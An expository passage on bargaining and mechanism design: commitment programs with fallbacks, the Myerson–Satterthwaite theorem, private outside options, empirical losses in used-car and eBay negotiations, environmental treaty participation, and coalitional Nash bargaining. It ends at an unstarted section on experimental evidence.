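The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda concedes that the second algorithm needs reworking because other programs can exploit its unconditional fallback. The likely fix is to make the fallback conditional, so that Iris's program offers Slot 3 only to programs that are no tougher on hers than they would be if it had no fallback. Jonas would then lose the fallback if he held out because of it, which would give him a reason not to.

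Jonas may still choose a tougher program from the start because he expects Iris's to have a fallback. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will give way and accept Slot 2. If a clash means no meeting, holding out is worth 0.6 to him on average, less than the 1 he would get by giving way. If a clash means Slot 3, holding out is worth 1.4. He therefore submits a program that holds out against everyone, and Iris's program can't detect that it is tougher than the one he would otherwise have submitted. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which takes each party's beliefs about the other's program as given, but expecting a fallback can make clashes more common.

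The agenda distinguishes two conditions a party might impose before agreeing to take part. Participation independence requires the other party's demands to be the same as if the first party hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the other party had known in advance that the first wouldn't take part. Jonas's new program meets the first condition, because it holds out whatever Iris does, but not the second, because he would have given way if he had known that she would offer no fallback. The Center hasn't decided whether the second condition is necessary. It would protect Iris better but would be harder for her to check, because Jonas's code shows what his program does, not what he would have submitted with different expectations.

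The agenda gives another reason to doubt the no-punishment assumption. A party might base its demands on a crude fact about the other, such as whether it renegotiates at all, because using more detailed information could leave the first party open to exploitation. The first party might then be tougher on every party that renegotiates, including those that make their fallback conditional. The theorem also assumes that the parties commit independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. The Center reports that in unpublished work the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it wants to check this more carefully.

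In practice, the parties may find it hard to verify what a program or policy would do in circumstances that never arise. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could approximate these programs by passing bills whose terms depend on other countries' bills. A published bill is easier to inspect than a government's intentions, but a legislature can usually amend it.

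The theorem also assumes that both parties know all the payoffs. Two countries can replace a war with a lottery only if they agree on each side's chance of winning, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength.

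## When only the party itself knows what refusal would yield

A party can exaggerate how good its alternatives are. Suppose Aruna would sell her house for as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, but neither knows the other's figure. Aruna can claim she would rather keep the house than take less than £65,000, and Mohan can claim he won't pay more than £55,000. If both stick to these claims, there is no sale.

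They could instead each report a figure in confidence to a mediator, who decides whether the house changes hands and at what price. Economists call this procedure a mechanism and usually require it to meet two conditions. The first is incentive compatibility, which means that each party does best by reporting its true figure, given that the other does so too. If the mediator set the price midway between the reports, Aruna would have a reason to overstate hers. The second is the participation constraint, which adapts individual rationality to private information. Once a party knows its own figure, but before it learns the other's, it must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.

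These conditions apply to much more than mediation. For any form of bargaining and any equilibrium in it, a mediator could ask the parties for their true figures, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original bargaining by acting as if it had a different figure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. This argument is known as the revelation principle, and it implies that if no truthful mechanism can achieve an outcome, no other form of bargaining can either.

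### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a risk-neutral buyer and seller who value an object independently. Each value can lie anywhere in a known interval, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale is worthwhile. They proved that no mechanism can then be incentive compatible, satisfy both participation constraints, run without outside money, and transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more.

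In the simplest case, the buyer's value *b* and the seller's value *s* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile half the time, and if every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain over all pairs would be 1/6.

One mechanism does make every worthwhile sale happen. The mediator charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. A party's report then affects whether there is a sale but not the price that party faces, so a lie can only cause a bad sale or prevent a good one. But each party receives the whole gain, *b* − *s*, so the mediator has to contribute *b* − *s*. This costs 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient mechanism that meets both conditions needs at least this large a subsidy.

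The mediator could try to recover the money by charging each party a fee of 1/12. Both would agree to this before learning their values, because each expects to gain 1/6. But a buyer who already knows her value *b* gets the object with probability *b* and then gains *b*/2 on average. Her expected gain is therefore *b*²/2, which covers the fee only if *b* is above about 0.41. Buyers with lower values refuse to take part, as do sellers with values above about 0.59, so the mediator doesn't collect their fees and the trades they would have made don't happen.

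If nobody could refuse to take part, the fees would cover the cost on average and every worthwhile sale would happen. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some people in them may expect to do worse than if no trade took place. The parties therefore lose good trades because each can refuse after learning its own value, not because of private information alone.

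### What the best mechanism gives up

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. To see which, let *d* be the difference *b* − *s*. A sale adds *d* to the total gains, but it also makes honesty more expensive. If buyers with value *b* get the object more often, every buyer with a higher value has more to gain by claiming to be one of them, and the mechanism has to leave those buyers better off to keep them honest. They make up a fraction 1 − *b* of all buyers. For the same reason it has to leave more to all sellers with values below *s*, who make up a fraction *s* of sellers. A sale therefore adds *d* to the gains and

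(1 − *b*) + *s* = 1 − *d*

to what the parties must receive. The gains can cover these amounts only if *d* averages at least 1/2 over all the sales that take place.

If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain per sale would be only 1/3. Dropping the sales with the smallest gains raises this average while losing the least total gain. If a sale requires the buyer to value the object at least *k* more than the seller does, the average is (1 + 2*k*)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when *k* is 1/4. The best feasible mechanism therefore transfers the object only when the difference is at least 1/4. This rules out 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but their gains are small. The expected gain, counting cases with no sale as zero, falls from 1/6 to 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84 percent, of what is possible.

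Two people can reach this limit without a mediator. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. Suppose Aruna and Mohan play this game, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything up to £100,000. Aruna asks for £58,333 and Mohan offers £55,000. They don't trade, although a sale would have been worth £20,000 to them together, and no other procedure would do better on average.

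The theorem can fail when its assumptions don't hold. If the seller's value is certain to be below 0.4 and the buyer's above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then efficient, but it stops being efficient if there is even a small chance of values throughout the ranges 1 to 4 for the seller and 0 to 3 for the buyer. The theorem also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to a party however much money it has. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption and show that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion also makes efficient trade possible, and argue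 that realistic amounts can be enough.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) recently settled how large the loss can be. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, they prove that the best feasible mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains for any independent values, and hardly more than half in the worst cases. The uniform case is therefore far from the worst. Earlier results had placed the guarantee between 32 and 74 percent. The guarantee improves when more is known about the values. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) find a guarantee of 8/9 when each side has only two possible values, and show that the same figure holds in markets where many buyers and sellers compete for partners.

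### When both sides know that a deal is worthwhile

Aruna and Mohan could not be sure that a sale was a good idea, but many negotiators can be sure that a deal is. For instance, two partners may both know that staying together beats splitting up, without knowing how well the other would do alone. Van Damme and Lang (2024) study this situation in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. Everybody knows the payoffs from every agreement, and that some agreement is better for both than none, but each party's disagreement payoff is private.

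In their example, two people, here called Nora and Omar, have to give an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Set the utility of the dollar at 1 and of nothing at 0. To someone who is neutral about risk, 25 cents is then worth 0.25. To someone who dislikes risk it is worth more, say 0.4, because it is certain. If Nora's figure is 0.4, Omar's is 0.25 and both know this, Nash's solution gives her the dollar with a probability of 57.5 percent. (Risk aversion lowered Ben's share in the square-root example. It raises Nora's because the safe payoff is the one she gets by refusing.)

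Now suppose that each knows only their own figure, but both know that both figures are below 0.5. A coin toss is then certain to be better for both than disagreement, so efficient mechanisms that satisfy the participation constraints exist. But none of them can give Nora a better chance at the dollar on the grounds that her figure is 0.4. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement, so she never receives the 25 cents, and she wants the best chance at the dollar whatever they are worth to her. If claiming 0.4 brought a better chance than claiming 0.25, she would always claim 0.4. Every claim must therefore bring her the same expected payoff, and if the mechanism also treats the two parties alike, it amounts to a fair coin toss.

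This argument assumes that Nora's figure carries no information about Omar's. Under that assumption, it works for a frontier of any shape and any number of parties. The figures may instead be negatively correlated, so that a good alternative for Nora tends to go with a bad one for Omar. Van Damme and Lang prove that the result can still hold in this case, even though Omar then has some evidence that Nora's claim is true. Their proof assumes that the frontier is a straight line and that the figures have full support, which means that every combination of possible figures has some chance of occurring.

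The proof uses security levels. On a straight frontier we can choose units so that the payoffs from any efficient outcome add up to 1. Choosing what to report is then a game in which one party's gain is the other's loss, and the two security levels in that game add up to 1. Nora must expect at least her security level from reporting honestly, whatever her figure, because she could otherwise ignore her figure and report in the way that guarantees that level. She can't expect more than that with any figure, since her average payoff would then be above her security level and Omar's would be below his. So she expects the same payoff with every figure.

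The result fails in several other cases. Suppose both parties know that one of them has a figure of 0.4 and the other 0.25, but not which. A mediator can give the dollar with 60 percent probability to whoever claims 0.4 and otherwise to the other, and leave both with 25 cents if their claims match. The party with 0.25 would get 40 cents on average by being honest and only 25 cents by lying, so both tell the truth and always agree. This works because matching claims prove that somebody lied, which they could not do under full support. Correlated figures can also affect an efficient outcome when there are three or more parties, or when the frontier is not straight and each party has at least three possible figures. The frontier is normally straight when the parties can pay each other, but it may not be if their budgets are tight.

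### What a private alternative is worth

With complete information, the standard solutions satisfy disagreement point monotonicity, so a better alternative never hurts its holder and often helps. Van Damme and Lang quote similar advice from the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, which holds that a party's power depends mainly on how attractive it finds not agreeing, and call it incomplete. Where their result applies, a better alternative helps its holder only if the holder can show it to the other side or if some worthwhile deals are not made.

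To see what is lost on the second route, suppose Omar's figure is known to be 0.25 and only Nora's is private. If she claims 0.25, they toss a fair coin for the dollar. If she claims 0.4, there is a 20 percent chance of no deal, and otherwise she wins the dollar with probability 56.25 percent. If her true figure is 0.25, she expects 0.5 from either claim and has no reason to lie. If it is 0.4, she expects 0.53 from the honest claim, because she gets 0.4 rather than 0.25 when there is no deal. Her higher figure raises her expected payoff by 0.03 and lowers Omar's from 0.5 to 0.4.

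The arrangement also works only if both parties walk away when the breakdown comes. Both then know a coin toss would be better, and if they expect to toss one after all, Nora would claim 0.4 whatever her figure was. Van Damme and Lang therefore think a solution has to be efficient when the parties can renegotiate. That excludes the best-known general solutions for private information, by Harsanyi and Selten and by Roger Myerson, because they usually lose some deals. Van Damme and Lang conclude that there is not yet a good solution for parties who cannot commit.

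Aiming for equal gains gives the worst result of all. To equalise gains, an arbitrator has to give a party more whenever its alternative is better. If the alternatives are private and independent, and the parties have no money of their own to compensate each other, the only mechanism that equalises their expected gains leaves both with their disagreement payoffs.

In a model by Hwang and Li (2017), in *Transparency of outside options in bargaining*, a seller posts a series of prices to a buyer who may receive an outside option along the way. If the seller can see the option arrive, the buyer has to take it immediately and can't use it to get a better price. Outside options can also change which buyers keep bargaining. If buyers with low values leave, the seller can infer that those who stay will pay more, so theory predicts that the seller earns more when buyers have an outside option than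 when they don't. Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, found the reverse in a laboratory test.

### Lying about the agreements themselves

So far the parties have lied only about what they would get without a deal, but they can also lie about how much they value each possible agreement. Stuart Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a party who knows everyone's preferences can make Nash's or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution select any outcome that both parties prefer to disagreement. It does this by claiming that every other such outcome is worse for it than no deal.

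Carol and Dan, for example, could choose a project worth 8 to her and 1 to him, or one worth 4 to her and 3 to him. Nash's solution is a lottery worth 5 to Carol and 2.5 to Dan. If Carol claims that the second project would be worth −10 to her, Nash's solution becomes the first project for certain. She gets 8 and Dan gets 1, and to Dan it looks as if the arbitrator has found the only reasonable compromise. A milder lie, such as −2, would leave some chance of the second project, because a lottery can compensate a party for an outcome it slightly dislikes. To manipulate the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a liar also has to adjust the other claims so that the chosen outcome looks equitable.

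Dan can do the same. If he claims the first project would be worth −10 to him while Carol tells her lie, no project or lottery appears acceptable to both, and they get nothing. Armstrong's method requires accurate knowledge of the other party's preferences, and he leaves open whether lying still benefits the liar without it. Someone who guesses wrong may claim to reject the only outcome the other would have accepted.

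### How many good trades fail in practice

Measuring this loss is hard because a researcher who sees a negotiation fail can't tell whether a deal was possible. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, addressed this problem using records of about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house, with the auction price as the first offer.

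A bidder should stay in the auction until the price reaches what the car is worth to him. A seller who accepts the first offer values the car at no more than that price, and one who ends the talks values it at no less. Larsen used the bids and the sellers' replies to estimate the distribution of buyers' values and to put upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' values, without assuming a particular theory of how the two sides haggle.

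When dealers were selling the cars, a sale would have benefited both sides in 82 to 87 percent of negotiations, but only about 65 percent ended in one. So 21 to 26 percent of the beneficial trades failed. These trades were worth more than those lost under the best mechanism in the uniform case, and 17 to 23 percent of the possible gains were lost. For cars from banks, rental companies and other large institutions, the loss was 12 to 20 percent.

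The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem explains very little of this loss. In the dealers' negotiations, the best feasible mechanism would have fallen short of full efficiency by only $9 to $59 per negotiation, while actual bargaining fell short by $422 to $1,139. Most buyers valued the car well above the seller's value, so the best mechanism would have had few close trades to give up. Larsen suggests that the parties may have settled into a wasteful equilibrium, or that alternating offers are inefficient. The theoretical optimum may also be unattainable, because designing it requires knowing how everyone's values are distributed. But private information could still cause most of the loss, since the parties would have much less reason to hold out if they knew each other's values.

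The auction itself seems to help because it selects the buyer willing to pay the most. Larsen estimates that 39 to 45 percent of the gains would be lost if the seller had to bargain with a random buyer instead.

Ordinary consumers appear to miss more worthwhile trades than car dealers do. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay, where buyers can respond to a listed price with an offer. For one popular phone, 27.6 percent of the negotiations ended in a sale, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8 percent, so at least 46 percent of the worthwhile trades failed. This minimum was 37 percent for the median product and ranged from 18 to 54 percent across products. These estimates rest on milder assumptions than the used-car estimates. Freyberger and Larsen found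 fewer such failures for new products than for used ones, and fewer when sellers had set eBay to accept or decline certain offers automatically.

The person who carries the offers also affects whether the parties reach a deal. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang compared the employees who handle the phone calls in used-car negotiations and found that the best were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best employees did this by helping the parties agree sooner, not by persuading those who disagreed to keep talking.

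## When more than two parties must agree to take part

Either party in a two-party negotiation can prevent an agreement by refusing, but when there are three or more, the others may go ahead without the party that refuses. What that party gets by refusing then depends on what the others do next. Some parties can also leave together and make a separate deal that gives each of them more than it could get alone.

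### Five countries and a treaty

Suppose each of five countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the five. No country would make the cut on its own, because it would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 1.

| Countries taking part | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 5 |
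| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 12.5 |

Full participation is efficient and gives each of the five countries 2.5, while a total breakdown gives each 0. But a country that refused alone would get 4, because the other four would continue without it and get 1.5 each rather than 0. Each country therefore prefers the full treaty to no treaty, but would like even more to be the only one outside it. Sharing the gains differently can't keep all five in, because they would need 4 each, or 20 in total, and the treaty produces only 12.5.

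Once one country has left, a second gains by following, because it gets 3 outside and 1.5 inside. Countries stop leaving when three members remain. If one of those three left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. Neither outsider wants to join, because it would get 1.5 instead of 3. The stable group therefore has three members, who get 0.5 each, while the two outsiders get 3 each. A country thinking of leaving the full treaty may well foresee that another will follow. It would then expect 3 instead of 4, which is still more than the 2.5 it gets by staying.

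The payoffs don't determine which three countries join. If the countries announce their decisions in turn and can't reverse them, the first two stay out and the last three have to join. McEvoy, in *Not It*, studies this kind of race to opt out, and notes that most coalitions that form to provide a public good do not require everyone to take part. (A public good is one that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it.)

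### Voluntary participation and the Coase theorem

Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, doubt that the Coase theorem holds, even when bargaining costs nothing. They argue that earlier treatments missed what "voluntary" implies. In their model, each party first decides separately whether to take part. Those who take part then bargain without friction and agree on whatever is best for them as a group, but they can't make anyone else pay.

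Their public good is all or nothing. Suppose five villages would each gain 1 from a flood wall that costs 2.5. At least three villages must share the cost for each to gain. If exactly three take part, they build the wall and gain about 0.17 each, while the other two gain 1. This is an equilibrium, because a village that dropped out would lose the wall and one that joined would have to share the cost. It is also efficient, since the wall costs the same however many villages pay. But if no village takes part, none can change the result by joining alone, so that is an equilibrium too.

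If the villages cannot settle which three will pay, each might decide at random whether to take part. If participants share the cost equally, the villages are in equilibrium when each takes part with a probability of about 27 percent, and they build the wall only about 13 percent of the time. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) notes that in Dixit and Olson's version of this equilibrium, an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the group grows.

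Dixit and Olson also find that even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. This may be because the smallest group that can afford a project always has less than one member's benefit left over; otherwise it could do without that member. In the flood wall example, three villages share a surplus of 0.5. If a thousand villages needed a wall costing 500.5, the 501 that paid for it would also share 0.5, or about 0.001 each, which would not be worth the trouble of attending a meeting. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency.

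Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, consider two objections. The first is that the Coase theorem requires well-defined property rights, which nobody has over a good that others can use for free. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why the parties could not coordinate on one. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer both objections by considering a good whose owner can exclude others.

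In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each family gains 8. But suppose one family refuses to contribute, and the other knows it can sell access later for half of what access is worth. The buyer would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. Each family would like to be the one that refuses, and they don't buy the good cable together in either of the equilibria without randomising.

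This depends on what a party can do by staying away. A family must be able to commit to hearing no offers until the other has bought a cable, which Ellingsen and Paltseva think should be uncontroversial. It must also be unable to make an offer in the meantime, which they admit is more debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, models the negotiation of contracts differently. It finds that two parties always reach an efficient outcome in the equilibria it considers, but that more than two sometimes can't when participation is voluntary. The threat to efficiency is therefore more robust in larger groups. Hong and Lim's *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory and found that the subjects fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted.

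### Treaties that no one can enforce

Countries can't rely on a court to hold them to a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members want to stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies such treaties, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has published a worked example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries.

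Unlike in the five-country example, each country chooses how much pollution to abate. A unit of abatement by any country is worth 10 to each of the ten countries, and a country that abates *q* units pays *q*²/8, so one more unit costs it about *q*/4. A country acting alone abates until this cost reaches 10, at 40 units. The *k* members of a treaty do what is best for them jointly, so each abates until the cost reaches 10*k*, at 40*k* units.

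Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800, and with all ten in it, each gets 20,000. As before, a treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined would get only 5,600, so none joins. If a member left, the other two would reduce their abatement from 120 units to 80, and the country that left would still get 4,600. The treaty raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the possible gain.

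The members' reaction to a departure is credible because abating less is in their own interest once the group is smaller. But in a large group, one country's departure hardly changes what is best for the rest, so they have no reason to cut abatement enough to hurt the leaver much.

The figure of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. The FAO reports that under other assumptions the stable number of countries ranges from none to all. However, most countries join only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. In the five-country example, if a cut cost 4.5 instead of 2.5, a treaty of all five would be stable because four countries could not profitably continue without the fifth, but each would gain only 0.5 from it. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that, depending on the problem, full cooperation may be unsustainable among three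 countries or sustainable among 200.

The assumption that countries are identical is also strong. The FAO points out that the model doesn't explain why three particular countries sign when each would prefer to stay outside. If some countries have more to gain from joining, it is easier to see which ones will join, but several treaties may then be stable.

### Ways to keep countries in

One reply to these results is that a treaty can set a minimum number of members. If the five-country treaty takes effect only when all five have ratified it, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 4, so every country has a reason to join. But after a refusal, the other four could get 1.5 each by dropping the rule, so a country that expects them to do so will still refuse. The rule works only if it is hard to change. A minimum of three would be credible, but it would bring in no more countries than would have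 joined anyway. Some treaties set no minimum. The FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the International Plant Protection Convention, with 81 signatories, as an example.

Sometimes the project makes every participant essential. Shinohara (2012), in *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, imagines three cities at different distances along a planned road to a metropolis. Each city benefits only if the road reaches it. Shinohara proves that when each party needs one particular amount of a public good, there is always an equilibrium that provides the efficient amount. In that equilibrium, any participant that dropped out would no longer get what it needs. If the parties gain something at several amounts, such an equilibrium may not exist.

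Members can also penalise outsiders. By leaving the five-country treaty, a country saves 2.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own cut, a net gain of 1.5. A trade penalty that cost outsiders more than 1.5 would keep everyone in. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, restricts members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls. But trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them. If a penalty would cost members more than it gains them, outsiders may doubt that members would impose it, as with any other threat that would hurt those who carry it out.

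Repeated play allows a harsher punishment. Suppose the five countries decide every year whether to make the cut, and agree to stop for good if anyone fails to. A country that cheats gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2.5 every year, so it will cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.375. But here too, the other four would rather continue without the cheater, and get 1.5 a year each, than stop forever. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a repeated game in which the punishments must leave countries no reason to renegotiate, and again concludes that treaties can do little.

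Side payments become more useful if some countries can commit. If three of the five bind themselves to stay in, they can pay the other two to join. Each of those two would need a payoff of 4, which is what it could get as the only outsider. That leaves 4.5 of the 12.5 for the three committed countries, or 1.5 each, which is better than the 0.5 they get in the stable group. But the countries they pay would still get more than they do, so each country has a reason to let others make the commitment.

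A less ambitious agreement may achieve more if more parties join it. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* compares procedures that would be efficient if everyone had to take part with one in which each participant decides how much to give. When people can stay out, more may join the second procedure, and both the expected amount of the public good and the expected payoffs can then be higher. Similarly, in an experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, few subjects joined a coalition whose rules required members to take full account of one another's benefits.

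### When staying out is dangerous

So far the outsiders have benefited from what the participants do. If it harms them instead, parties are easily persuaded to take part, even on terms nobody would have wanted. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti analysed this case in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

Suppose a seller has one missile and two hostile neighbours could buy it. Each would gain 5 by owning it and lose 8 if the other owned it. The best outcome for the neighbours together is no sale, because one would gain 5 from a sale and the other would lose 8. The seller announces that if either refuses to take part, the other will get the missile. If both take part, the seller will keep it and charge each of them just under 8. Each neighbour pays because it would lose 8 by refusing, so the seller collects almost 16 without selling the missile.

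Participation is individually rational here only because the seller's threat has made refusal so bad. Each neighbour ends up almost 8 worse off than if the seller had never appeared, so this is extortion when judged against the default. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti assume that the seller can commit to the whole procedure. In this example, much of the threat would be credible even without this commitment, because if one neighbour refused, the seller could earn 5 by selling to the other but would earn nothing by keeping the missile.

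### When groups can refuse together

Suppose Priya, Quinn and Rosa can earn 120 together. Priya and Quinn could earn 100 without Rosa, but any other pair, or anyone working alone, would earn nothing. An equal split of the 120 is efficient and gives each of them 40, which is more than they could earn alone. But Priya and Quinn would both do better by leaving together and taking 50 each.

An outcome is in the core if no group of parties could leave and give all its members more. This condition is the usual form of individual rationality when the group is a single party, and it excludes any outcome that all the parties could improve on when the group is everyone. Here the core contains every division of the 120 that gives Priya and Quinn at least 100 between them and Rosa at least 0.

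Among such outcomes, *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) selects the one with the largest product of payoffs. For this team, that gives Priya and Quinn 50 each and Rosa 20. If the pair could earn only 75 without Rosa, they would have no reason to leave an equal split, and all three would get 40. This follows the outside option principle, applied to a group: the pair's alternative has no effect unless it is worth more than 80, and above that the pair gets exactly what it is worth.

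Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive the rule from conditions on the solution, as Nash did for two parties. Their solution maximises

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂) … (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

over all feasible outcomes that no group can block, where *x* is a party's payoff and *d* its disagreement payoff. A group can block an outcome if it has a threat, meaning a set of payoffs available to it alone, that gives every member more. The disagreement payoffs are subtracted from what each party gets, while the threats only limit which outcomes are available.

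This difference comes from a new condition that Vohra and Ray add to versions of Nash's conditions. Suppose no group can block either of two outcomes, and the rule permits the first. Then there must be some way to multiply each party's payoffs in both outcomes by a factor above 1, without changing the threats, so that the rule still permits the first. Without group threats, scale invariance already guarantees this.

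The condition excludes rules that subtract something from the payoffs of a group's members to reflect the group's threat. In Vohra and Ray's example, two of three parties could leave and get either (6, 0) or (0, 6), and the three together can choose between (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). A rule that subtracted 1 from the payoffs of each of the two before multiplying all three payoffs would rank the outcomes equally, because 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4 are both 4. But enlarging the payoffs by any amount makes the subtraction matter less and breaks the tie in favour of (2, 2, 4), so the rule can't keep permitting (3, 3, 1). Vohra and Ray call their condition natural and weak, but it is hard to have strong intuitions about such a tie. Their rule also fits the logic of outside options, which is probably a better reason to accept it.

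### Disagreement payoffs and individual threats

A party acting alone can also have a threat, which Vohra and Ray distinguish from its disagreement payoff. An earlier version of the paper, *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), matches the disagreement payoff to what Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called an impasse payoff, and the individual threat to what they called an outside option.

Suppose Rosa has an alternative worth 30 and the other two have none, even as a pair. If her alternative is a job she can take only by leaving, the team still splits the 120 equally, because her share of 40 is more than 30. If she earns the 30 while the talks continue, the solution first subtracts it from the 120 and then splits the surplus of 90 equally, so Rosa gets 60 in total and the others get 30 each.

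In some cases, the two quantities are the same, and scale invariance then requires the solution to subtract that amount, as Nash's does. When the threat comes from a group, there is no obvious amount to subtract from each member's payoff, because Priya and Quinn could divide their 100 in many ways. But if they already run a business together and earn 50 each while they negotiate with Rosa, those earnings are their individual disagreement payoffs. The surplus is then only 20, and Rosa gets 6.7 instead of 20.

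### Whether a group's threat is credible

Vohra and Ray argue that a group that leaves should expect to divide its earnings by the same rule as the full team. Priya and Quinn would split their 100 equally if they left, so their only credible threat is to leave for 50 each. The team can prevent this by giving one of them 50. The revised solution therefore gives either Priya or Quinn 50 and the others 35 each. If Priya gets the 50, Quinn would gain by leaving with her, but Priya has no reason to go because she would still get 50.

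This result is less convincing than the first one because Quinn could offer Priya 55 to leave with him and keep 45 himself, and both would be better off. Vohra and Ray rule out such deals by assuming that every group follows the same rule, which suits parties who share a strong norm about how to divide their earnings. The core better describes parties who will take any deal that pays them more.

However, the core may be empty. Suppose three people can earn 100 together and any two can earn 80. An agreement in the core would have to give each pair at least 80, or 240 across the three pairs. That counts each person twice, so the three would need at least 120. They have only 100, so some pair can always do better on its own. If equal splits are the only credible threats, by contrast, the solution gives two of them 40 each and the third 20, although their positions are identical. Vohra and Ray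 prove that some efficient agreement always survives when payoffs are transferable, bargaining weights are consistent across groups, and the full group can earn at least as much as any two separate groups combined. The proof assumes that what a group earns doesn't depend on what outsiders do.

### What the others do after a group leaves

When what a group can get by leaving depends on what the others do, the group has to predict whether the others will stay together. Vohra and Ray start with everyone acting alone and work up to larger groups, checking at each step whether the members could divide the gains in a way that keeps the group together. The results show what a group would face if it left a larger agreement.

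In one example, three identical countries control pollution, and each country's costs rise with the cube of its effort. Full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 3.46. If one leaves, the other two get 2.89 each by continuing to cooperate and 2.67 each by splitting up, so they stay together. The country that leaves gets 3.50, slightly more than it would get by staying, so it leaves. Since any of the three could get 3.50 this way, no division of the total keeps them all in.

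A cartel of three identical firms can be more stable. If the cartel's profit is 36, each firm gets 12. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would get 16 and they would get 8 each. But those two could get 9 each by splitting up. A firm thinking of leaving should therefore expect the others to split up, which would leave it with only 9, so it stays. If the firms' costs differ, the remaining two may stay together, and the cartel may fail. In one such case, the three firms could get 64, 36 and 21.8 by leaving, slightly more in total than the cartel's profit of 121.

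In a research race, a group of firms can break up because two of them would gain by leaving together, even if no firm would gain by leaving alone. Suppose three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and firms that pool their research make much faster progress. Two firms that left together would get more than two thirds of the prize's value between them and nearly shut out the third. An equal split gives each firm at most a third, so any two would rather leave. To stay together, the group must give at least two firms what they would get as a breakaway pair. The remaining firm accepts a smaller share because it would do worse alone against the other two.

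## Checking the predictions against how people bargain

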